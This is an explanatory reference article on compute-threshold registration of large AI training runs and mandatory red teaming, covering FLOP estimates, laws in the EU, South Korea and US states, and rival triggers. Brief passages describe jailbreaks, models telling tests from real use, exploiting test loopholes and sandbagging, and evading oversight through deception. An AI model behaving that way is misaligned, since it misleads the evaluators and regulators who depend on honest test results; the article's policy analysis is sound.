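# Compute-Threshold Registration of Large AI Training Runs and Mandatory Red Teaming

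## What compute thresholds, registration and red teaming are

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in a law or proposal, above which the developer of an AI model takes on legal duties. Some laws only require the developer to tell an authority about the model or about itself. Others also require red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find dangerous abilities and ways around its safeguards. Compute thresholds and mandatory red teaming are both recent, and the first compute threshold in any government's rules dates from October 2023. As of December 2026, the European Union, South Korea and California apply compute thresholds, and New York and Illinois will join them on 1 January 2027.

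### Training runs and their size

An AI model of the kind these laws cover consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the process that sets these weights. The developer feeds in examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm measures the error in the model's predictions and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages. Pre-training comes first and gives the model its broad knowledge, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes the resulting model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones.

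Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed in a training run, measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which is a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A developer with few chips can reach the same total as one with many by training for longer, and a compute threshold treats the two alike. Training compute excludes inference compute, the operations a finished model uses to answer its users. For a popular model, inference compute can eventually exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

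The legal thresholds of 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are easier to understand when converted into chip time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, state that an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 530,000 chip-weeks. Real runs never reach full speed, because chips wait for data and for one another. For illustration, the table below assumes 40% of full speed, a run of thirteen weeks and a rent of two dollars per chip-hour.

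| Training compute | A100 chips needed for 13 weeks | Rent for the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | about 100 | about $450,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 10,000 | about $45 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 100,000 | about $450 million |

Newer chips are several times faster and do more work per dollar, so these figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. The last row is still consistent with Bengio and colleagues' estimate that the resources for a leading system, including data and staff, now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

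A well-funded university group could pay for the first row. The European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 as a rough sign that a model counts as general-purpose. At 10^25 the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk", its term for risk of large-scale harm. The American threshold is 10^26, ten times higher. Heim and Koessler report that the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate it takes about twenty months to go from the European threshold to the American one.

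### What a government can put on file

A rule can apply to the training run, the model, the developer or the computing cluster, and this choice determines what the authority learns and how early.

Registration comes before red teaming. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about ongoing or planned work on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a stage when there might be nothing to test yet.

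A filing about the model comes later than one about the training run and can contain more information. *AI Model Registries*, by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, proposes a national database of commercial and safety-relevant facts about frontier models. Developers would report each qualifying model before deploying it publicly. By then, the developer knows a good deal about what the model can do, and may have been using it inside the company for months.

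*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that statutes cover large AI developers, whatever models they are building. New York has moved partly towards this approach. Its legislature first used compute to decide who counts as a "large frontier developer" and then switched to revenue, though a developer still needs a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to fall under the law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A large frontier developer must file a statement giving names, addresses, major owners and three contact persons (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The section does not list the size of training runs or the abilities of models among the required contents, although the state office may ask for more.

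The cluster is the hardware itself. CNAS (2023), a Washington institute for security policy, recommended tracking the data centres that can efficiently produce frontier models and requiring their operators to check the identity of customers who use large amounts of compute. Some developers rent their chips, so this rule would also cover companies that train no models themselves but know who does. Executive Order 14110 also had a cluster rule. It set its limit as a computing speed because a cluster has a capacity but no running total of computation. The weakness of registering clusters is that the same machines can train models or serve them to customers, so listing a large cluster shows only that a training run could happen there.

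### How strong the duty is

Notification is the lightest duty, since the developer only has to inform the authority and can then carry on. Registration adds an entry in an official register, which the developer must keep current and the authority may publish. Under a testing duty, the developer or an outsider it has given access must examine the model and record the results as evidence. Unlike the other three, a licence requirement forbids the activity until the authority permits it.

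Laws combine these measures in different ways. The EU requires notification and testing but not a licence, while New York requires registration and lets the developer choose the tests.

An official has discretion to refuse a licence but not a registration, though a registration requirement can otherwise look much like a licence. New York's section bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current statement on file and have paid their share of the office's costs. By this test it creates a register, because it contains no approval step and gives no grounds for refusing a complete statement. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. None of the regimes in force in December 2026 that this reference covers requires a licence to train or release a model.

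Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 rules out mandatory government approval under the current US scheme. It states that nothing in it shall "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Lennett (2026), *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). *Check Before Launch*, by the think tank Third Way, proposes compulsory vetting of frontier models before release, arguing that a laboratory can leave a voluntary framework whenever it likes.

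### Red teaming

The term "red teaming" comes from war games, in which one group of officers plays the enemy. American planners in the Cold War called that group red, after the Soviet Union, and it tried to defeat the home side's plan before a real opponent could. The US military applied the practice to computer security in the 1970s, when it had "tiger teams" try to break into its own computers. Companies now hire specialists to do the same to their networks.

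The aim of red teaming is harder to define for AI than for network security, where an intruder either gets in or doesn't. One reason is that "red teaming" covers two kinds of AI test.

Tests of dangerous ability assess what harm a model could do if malicious people used it or if no one could control it. Executive Order 14110 listed typical concerns: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human oversight through deception. Tests of safeguards check whether the protections around the model work. Testers try to talk the model out of its refusals, disguise a forbidden request as harmless, or get past the filters that screen its inputs and outputs. A method that succeeds is called a jailbreak.

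Tests of a model's abilities and tests of its safeguards need different set-ups, and confusing them can make a model seem safer than it is. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still know the answers, so testers measuring ability must first remove the refusals and then try to bring out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. Testers measuring safeguards need the version the public will get, with every protection running. The two sets of results also have to be read together, because a weak safeguard matters little if the model has no dangerous abilities. A strong safeguard matters a great deal on a very able model, but it gives no protection if somebody steals the weights and runs the model without it.

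### From a planned run to a decision

Compute thresholds determine which training runs must be registered, and red teaming tests the models those runs produce. Suppose a company books enough chips for a run of 2 × 10^26 operations. It can calculate that total before the run starts, which is a large part of why lawmakers chose compute as the trigger. If the total crosses the threshold, the company must file, so the authority knows whom to contact and roughly when a new model will exist. Testers then probe the finished model, and their findings inform the decision whether to release it, release it with stronger safeguards, or hold it back.

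Heim and Koessler argue that compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for harm, so it should serve as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. They think the final choice of protections should depend on better evidence, such as tests of the model's abilities. They do allow precautions based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them later if they turn out to be unnecessary.

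In 2025, companies tested models and acted on the results largely without being legally required to. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies released new models with additional safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also warn that testing is becoming less dependable because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed.

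### Where the rules came from

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments knew only what companies chose to disclose about large AI models. They proposed a national register for models above a threshold of size and capability, set slightly above GPT-4. Developers would confidentially report each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities, but would not hand over the weights or the data. It would be unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or buy its services, so customers would ask for proof of registration and help enforce the rule. Penalties for deceptive filings would include removal from the register.

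Hadfield and colleagues presented this as milder than licensing, with no other substantive duties for the time being. But it is stronger than it looks, because if nobody may use an unregistered model, an authority that can remove a model from the register can take it off the market. Hadfield and colleagues also conceded that most of those who complied would be harmless, and saw a benefit in that, since the register would expose the people who tried to avoid it. The register can do this only if someone can detect unreported training runs. *AI Model Registries* (2024), their later work with McKernon's group, developed the idea into a full design. Another 2023 paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* by Anderljung and colleagues, was among the few early works to suggest thresholds based on training compute.

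President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first compute threshold in October 2023, and the EU adopted its AI Act the following year. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also had a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and the states took the lead in the United States. California then passed a lighter law, SB 53. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits of compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

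Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI statute by 2 December 2026, when Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on the debate over whether it should override state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with a 10^26 threshold, was being rewritten at the end of November so that stronger state laws would survive it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Executive Order 14409 uses a classified benchmark of cyber ability as its trigger instead of compute. Developers whose models meet the benchmark may offer the government up to 30 days of access before release (National Law Review, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

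In the table, "large" means annual revenue above $500 million.

| Place and instrument | Threshold | What the developer files | Is testing required? | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification of the model to the Commission; serious incidents | Yes, including adversarial testing | Binding |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | Results of its risk management, to the science ministry | Risk assessment, with no set red-team exercise | Binding since January 2026 |
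| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties if large | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | No set test; large developers publish a safety framework | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations; more duties if large | Incidents, within 72 hours; if large, also a disclosure statement and summaries of risk from internal use | No set test; large developers must follow their own published framework | Enacted, in effect from 1 January 2027 |
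| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Similar to California | No set test; independent audit of compliance | Enacted, in effect from the start of 2027 |
| US federal, Executive Order 14409 | None; classified cyber benchmark | Nothing compulsory | No; early government access by invitation | Voluntary |
| US federal, FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations | Under revision | Under revision | Proposed |

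## Choosing what triggers the duty

Every registration or testing law needs a trigger, a measurable fact that decides which models or companies the law covers. Nobody can measure the harm a model will cause before the model exists, so lawmakers have to use a stand-in for that harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047, describes thresholds as imperfect but necessary. It also advises lawmakers to provide a way to change both the metric and the threshold value, in case the metric stops being a good stand-in.

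### The case for training compute

Heim and Koessler defend compute as the trigger by listing six useful properties, five of them practical. The other, which is the most important and the most disputed, is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and therefore riskier.

Compute is easy to measure. A developer can calculate it from the model's design and the amount of training data, or estimate it from records of hardware use. The result is a single number that keeps its meaning from year to year, whereas benchmarks go out of date.

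Training compute is also known early. Large runs cost so much that companies estimate the total compute before they begin, so they can book chips and set budgets. An authority can therefore ask for strong security during training, when a thief could already copy the weights.

Outsiders can check how much computation a training run used. A cloud company that rents out chips can measure a customer's use without seeing the model's architecture or training data, which developers guard closely.

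Compute is hard to evade, at least for a developer with a given training method. Cutting the compute to stay under the line generally produces a weaker model. A benchmark trigger offers an easier way out, because a developer can build a model that does badly on the named test and keeps the underlying ability. (Better methods do lower the compute needed for a given ability over time, which is a reason to revise the number.)

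Training runs that use more compute cost more, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26. They assume H100 chips (newer than the A100s in the table of chip costs above) at $1.80 an hour, and they count only the final run, excluding staff and experiments. Few universities or start-ups have $70 million for one run. A fixed threshold will protect them less over time, however, because the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years.

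### Scaling laws

The claim that compute tracks capability rests on scaling laws. These are regularities that researchers, among them Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, found by training many models of different sizes and comparing the results. They relate compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its data. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The basic form is a power law:

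L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because some of the next words in any text are unpredictable. A and α are constants that researchers fit to past runs. If α is 0.05, for example, using ten times as much compute multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Each tenfold increase therefore cuts that part by about 11%, whether compute rises from 10^23 to 10^24 or from 10^25 to 10^26.

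The formula explains why compute is useful to regulators. Caputo (2025) points out that they can roughly predict what kind of advance a new model will be from the resources that went into it. But the curve is smooth, with no kink at 10^25 or 10^26, so regulators cannot use it to determine where danger begins. The constants also depend on how models are built, so a new architecture or better data gives a different curve.

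Predicting loss from compute is only the first step in estimating risk. Loss must then be related to capability, and capability to risk. Heim and Koessler say that each of these relationships is loose. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though on a few of these, further scaling improved performance again. Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly while loss falls gradually. This can happen when testers score only completed tasks. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, raising its reliability on each step from 80% to 90% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole task from 11% to 35% to 60%.

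How much risk a given capability creates depends on factors outside the model, which training compute doesn't measure. The same model does more harm when more people want to misuse it, when fewer defenders can use it to protect themselves, and when hospitals and power companies are poorly run.

### A first filter

Because this chain is loose, Heim and Koessler want compute used only as a first filter. Their view reflects a more general rule that a crude proxy should trigger duties that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as filing a notice or running tests. Expensive or lasting duties need a proxy closer to the risk itself, and stricter duties should have higher thresholds.

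Other fields of law also use thresholds to decide what to examine closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts some ecological assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site in depth only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks. Officials and companies use this threshold to identify which platforms to examine, without assuming that a platform becomes dangerous when it reaches 45 million users.

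False alarms from a filter are acceptable if developers can contest them afterwards. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations can argue that it poses no systemic risk. Models that the filter misses are a worse problem, because nobody examines them.

Heim and Koessler also argue that rules on some harms should apply regardless of compute, as should criminal law and liability for damage. A biased hiring tool, for example, does harm through the way an employer uses it, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one.

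Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written a month after the SB 1047 veto, defends compute thresholds on grounds of cost. Newsom had asked whether the law should consider a system's actual risks instead of its compute. The article replies that somebody has to decide which models to test. Without a filter, every new model would need expensive testing for dangerous abilities, which the largest companies could afford but many start-ups could not. This is a good argument against testing every model, but a weaker one against using a different filter.

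### The rival measures

Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible metrics against their six properties, in what they call a first pass. The table gives their ratings for the main candidates. "Effective compute" means training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new technique gets the same performance from half the operations, each operation counts double.

| Metric | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to evade | Known before training | Checkable from outside | Tracks cost |
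|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High | Medium to high |
| Amount and quality of data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Yes | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
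| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium | Medium to high |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium | Medium |

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and anyone with the model can count them. But some designs contain many parameters and use only a fraction of them for each input, which inflates the count without a matching gain in ability. Developers can also prune parameters from a finished model with little loss of performance. The quantity of training data is easy to state in words or bytes, but its quality matters as much and has no standard measure. Compute already reflects both model size and data quantity, because training a bigger model or training on more text takes more operations.

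Capability tests come closer to what lawmakers care about. Heim and Koessler rate them "medium" for ease of measurement, which looks generous given that they also call such tests very challenging. Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the answer, and failing to elicit an ability does not prove it is absent. Companies can choose flattering tests, and either a company or a deceptive model can lower the results on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Above all, capability tests require an existing model, so they cannot trigger a notice about a planned run.

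Effective compute shares this problem, and its value depends on the performance measure the regulator chooses. Heim and Koessler advise against using it in regulation for now, though they find it promising and think companies can use it internally.

A risk estimate addresses harm directly and is possible before training starts. But because there is little history to draw on and a model has a vast number of possible uses, the estimate depends on expert judgement and may omit the scenario that matters. User numbers can be measured far more reliably, and they are relevant to accidents and some kinds of misuse because more users create more opportunities for both. However, a company can count users only after it releases the model, and user numbers don't help with a model stolen before release.

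Heim and Koessler did not rate a developer's revenue or research spending, but both can be judged on the same properties. Company accounts, which auditors already check, record both before a run begins. A threshold based on either would also spare small firms. Neither figure provides much information about a particular model, and revenue can lag years behind capability because a company can train very large models on investors' money before it sells anything. Research spending rises earlier, but it is hard to decide which projects count.

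### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold that people often treat as alternatives. A compute threshold only identifies which models deserve a closer look. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as give a novice real help with a biological weapon, that requires its developer to add safeguards before going ahead. A risk threshold sets how much harm, at what likelihood, is too much.

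Risk thresholds are common in older industries. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. An AI risk threshold might prohibit a model from raising the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

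Engineers can estimate the aviation figure from long records of failures, but nobody has such records for frontier models. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mostly to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk it will accept. It then maps how a model could contribute to harm, and works out the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit and the safeguards that would bring it back down. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company relies mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. US nuclear regulators use risk limits in a similarly indirect way.

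Setting a risk limit makes somebody say openly how much danger is acceptable and why a capability threshold sits where it does. But a company that must stay below the limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limits, because this means weighing harms to the public against benefits and the expense of precautions. They give compute no part in judging whether a risk is acceptable.

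A legislature could still use capability to trigger coverage. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on the abilities relevant to each law's risks, and to let that definition change as the technology does. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach by defining "high-impact capabilities" in comparison with the most advanced models, but in practice it presumes that a model has these capabilities based on compute. Executive Order 14409 relies only on a test of ability, a classified cyber benchmark.

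### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want statutes to cover large developers instead of models. They think training compute is a bad proxy and that no one has found a better property of models to replace it. They don't object to proxies in general, which the law uses constantly.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main evidence is OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, which appeared around the time of the SB 1047 veto. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. Part of the gain in these models came from training methods that use relatively little compute, and part came from inference compute, which a training threshold does not count. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect disputes over which operations count toward the total, and they expect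 states to answer differently.

They reject a capability trigger partly because capabilities are hard to test. They also argue that the main purpose of regulating frontier AI at this stage is to find out what the risks are, and a law that applies only after someone has found a dangerous ability comes too late for that. Such a law also discourages developers from looking, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability becomes subject to the law before a competitor that searches less. This matters because the public depends on developers' own research for much of what it knows about these risks.

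Regulating uses has problems too. Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on decisions such as hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan say its definition of a decision was so broad that a small business advertising a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Such a law burdens millions of ordinary users and does little about a model that learned during training to deceive people, because users cannot see or repair the defect.

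The positive argument is that many frontier risks arise from the firm as a whole, and rules attached to individual models address them badly. A company can let a foreign government steal an algorithm that makes powerful models cheap to train. It can fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It can run dozens of small models as one system, with each model below the compute threshold. Or it may own a highly capable model with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model with some, where the danger comes from combining them.

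Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. American law approves drugs one at a time, which suits a product that takes years to develop and does not change after it leaves the factory. Banks change their products constantly, and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. For these reasons, much of banking law regulates the institution.

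Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must be directed at broadly capable models trained on large and varied data. Legislators could change the amount or count only spending on compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a trigger to need fewer updates than one based on models, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology, and legislators without technical training can follow it. In 2025 they estimated that five to ten US firms were producing frontier systems.

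With an entity trigger, nobody also has to decide when a fine-tuned or combined model counts as new. The company could report regularly on dangerous abilities in anything it trains, stores or deploys, and report separately before any decision likely to add substantial risk, whether or not it calls the result a new model.

A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to keep each one under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic. Under banking law, for instance, regulators check which companies are under common control. They also think an attempt would be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

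Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the objection that the trigger covers too little. If dangerous abilities spread to models that are cheap to train, spending will no longer identify the developers who pose serious risks. They concede that they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier, but suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They also argue that the largest developers would still need separate oversight because new kinds of risk would appear in their systems first.

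The sample text is also vague about which research counts. It covers research aimed at abilities comparable to or above "typical human cognition", and it is unclear whether, say, a search company's work on ranking results qualifies. Disputes about which salaries and chips to count would replace disputes about which operations to count. The answer hardly matters for a company spending $10 billion, but it matters a great deal for one spending $900 million on some definitions and $1.1 billion on others. Still, accountants and courts are used to that sort of question.

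Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe hybrids. A law could regulate a whole company once it trains one model above 10^26 operations, or it could require both a large model and a large budget. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which use compute and revenue tests, are broadly hybrids of this kind. Ball and Ramakrishnan call a hybrid a possible step towards a fuller entity-based law. But like a pure compute trigger, a hybrid fails to cover a rich company whose models all stay below 10^26 operations.

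### Is the link from compute to risk too weak?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, argues that existing thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. Her main reasons are that smaller models keep getting better and that researchers cannot predict which abilities will appear at a given scale.

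For the first part, she uses a public leaderboard of language models. She plots the large models (those with more than 13 billion parameters) that scored below the best small model of the day, and finds that their number grew over two years. Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters, and Llama-3 8B beat Falcon 180B. She credits cleaner data and better training techniques, which can make up for a model's smaller size.

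This evidence against FLOP thresholds is weaker than it looks because it is based on parameter counts. The legal threshold is set in operations, and a developer can use a great many operations on a small model by training it on far more text. The evidence also compares older models with newer ones. That shows the compute needed for a given ability falls over time, which Heim and Koessler accept, but not that the most dangerous models built in a given year are likely to come from small runs.

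The second part of Hooker's argument is harder to answer. Setting a threshold at 10^26 implies some belief about what happens around 10^26, and Hooker finds that the governments which chose 10^25 and 10^26 gave no justification for either. She adds that some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised private data, grow with scale, but do so in models far below both thresholds. Heim and Koessler could reply that regulators look at large models because they are uncertain about them. That is a sound reason to examine the largest models first, but it does not justify any particular threshold, nor would it justify requiring costly safeguards based on compute alone.

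Heim and Koessler predicted in 2024 that if the link between compute and risk weakened, it would do so gradually. That prediction has not held up well. By early 2025, Caputo saw increasing evidence that progress through ever larger pre-training was ending, with serious consequences for rules that assumed it would continue. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats Hooker's objection and adds that a developer can fine-tune a model for typically less than 1% of its pre-training compute, or obtain comparable abilities cheaply through distillation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) is less critical, treating a threshold as a simple but imprecise way to pre-select models for evaluation and reporting.

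Transformer argued in 2024 that the leading language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute. It acknowledged o1 as a difficulty, and suggested either counting more kinds of compute or also covering any model whose abilities match those of models above the threshold, though it called the second option "a bit of a fudge". A simpler fix may be to apply the duty to a whole company once any of its models crosses the threshold. The maker of o1-mini also trains some of the largest models in the world, so the law would cover o1-mini if one of those crossed the threshold. The compute trigger would then miss only strong models from companies that never do a large run.

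Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with several performance measures in a risk index. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on her essay, makes similar suggestions. An index could cover a capable small model. But it would lose most of the advantage of early filing, because a company planning a run could not be sure whether it would be covered. That would depend on what its competitors released and how well its own unfinished model performed.

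In *Beyond FLOPs*, the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn raise a separate objection about incentives. They worry that developers will stop training just below the threshold and release models that are more error-prone than they need to be. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an article in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that companies would gain another reason to use less compute. How much this matters depends on the duty. A company competing to have the best model is unlikely to weaken it to avoid filing a form, but might do so to avoid a long and expensive audit. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn still want a bright line of some sort, because a test with several vague parts would leave developers unsure whether the law applied to them.

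### Small biological models

Newsom wrote in his veto message that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones SB 1047 covered, or more so. Biology is the obvious case. Some models predict protein shapes or generate new biological sequences, and a tool for designing medicines may also help someone design a toxin.

The case for compute based on the six properties is much weaker for specialised biological tools. According to Heim and Koessler, these tools need roughly a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters much more. Their scaling laws are also far less well established. A threshold low enough to catch them would also cover many laboratories and small companies, so it would no longer spare small developers.

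Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. By outside estimates, one model had reached it as of July 2024. The US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI companies, in force since January 2025, uses 10^24 for the same kind of model. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether biological thresholds make sense. They think such thresholds may suit language models trained on biological sequences better than narrow tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures. For narrow tools, a trigger based on the model's intended use or training data seems more promising than any compute threshold.

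### Did FLOP thresholds crowd out better standards?

A ready-made compute threshold may have let lawmakers put off the harder job of defining dangerous abilities and agreeing how to test for them. Cohere similarly warns that thresholds could divert safety staff and resources from risks that already exist. Hooker argues that because governments have few technical experts, they should say openly which future risks justify assigning those experts to models that do not exist yet.

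The charge is hard to prove because it concerns what governments would otherwise have done. Executive Order 14110 is some evidence against it, since the order used its compute threshold to obtain red-team results, which are evidence about ability. The slow progress on standards also has a simpler explanation, which is that the science is unsettled. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who dislike compute thresholds, describe the measurement of dangerous properties as murky and contested. Heim and Koessler reject the choice between compute and capability and expect to need both. The charge would be fair against a government that set a compute threshold, collected the notices and never developed the tests.

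### Three invented developers

Suppose a government is choosing between three triggers. The compute rule covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The capability rule covers anyone whose model can help with biological weapons, as measured by an agreed test. The revenue rule covers AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Northgate is an established software company with revenue of $30 billion. It trains a general model for office work with 4 × 10^26 operations, and the model is no help with weapons. Kestrel is a two-year-old start-up with $40 million in revenue and large investments. It spends $1.5 billion on research in a year and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations that passes the weapons test. Helix is a thirty-person biology company with revenue of $12 million. It trains a specialised model with 5 × 10^22 operations, and this model also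 passes the test. Renting the chips for Helix's training run would cost about $225,000 under the earlier assumptions for A100s.

| Developer | Compute rule | Capability rule | Revenue rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate: rich, large run, harmless model | Covered before training | Missed | Covered before training |
| Kestrel: low revenue, large run, dangerous model | Covered before training | Covered only after a test | Missed |
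| Helix: small company, small run, dangerous model | Missed | Covered only if someone tests | Missed |

The compute rule covers Northgate unnecessarily, but Northgate only has to submit a filing and undergo a round of tests, after which the authority can drop any precautions. The rule does not cover Helix, and lowering the threshold to 10^22 to include it would also cover a great many harmless models.

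The capability rule is the most accurate in principle, since it picks out exactly the two dangerous models, but no one can know whether it applies to a model without testing that model. The rule doesn't require Helix to run the test, so it works for Helix only if another law makes biology companies test their models, and that law needs its own trigger. For Kestrel, the rule takes effect only after training has finished, when the weights already need protecting.

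The revenue rule covers only the harmless company of the three. Replacing revenue with Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion in research spending would bring in Kestrel, but not if Kestrel cut that spending to $800 million. California and New York impose their heavier duties only on companies with both large compute and high revenue, so Kestrel would face only the lighter ones. A rule that accepted either large compute or high research spending would cover Northgate and Kestrel from the start, even if Kestrel cut back on one of them. Covering Helix would still require a separate rule for biological models.

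## Counting the operations in a training run

A compute threshold is useful only if a developer can tell whether a run exceeds it. Developers can estimate the total from the model's design or from hardware use, and both methods work well for a simple run. Deciding which computations count toward the model's total is harder. The EU has written detailed rules on this, and California addresses it in one sentence.

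### Counting from the model's design

For most language models, the estimate is a single multiplication:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. A token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than a word. If the model trains on the same text twice, that text's tokens count twice.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. Nearly all of this work is multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the results, so each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. In the backward pass, the training algorithm calculates how the error would change if each weight changed, which takes another 2. It also calculates how the error would change if the inputs to each layer changed, because it uses that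 result in the calculations for the previous layer. This takes 2 more, for a total of 6.

A model generating text runs only the forward pass, which takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Developers now train on large amounts of generated text, so this lower rate also matters for the count.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula for some dense models, which use every weight to process every token. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design. Their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The other experts don't process that token, so P should be the number of active parameters, meaning those used for any one token.

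DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its developer. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, while counting all of them gives 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The guidelines define P as the total number of parameters and give no formula for mixture-of-experts models, so a developer who overlooked the word "dense" would overcount eighteenfold.

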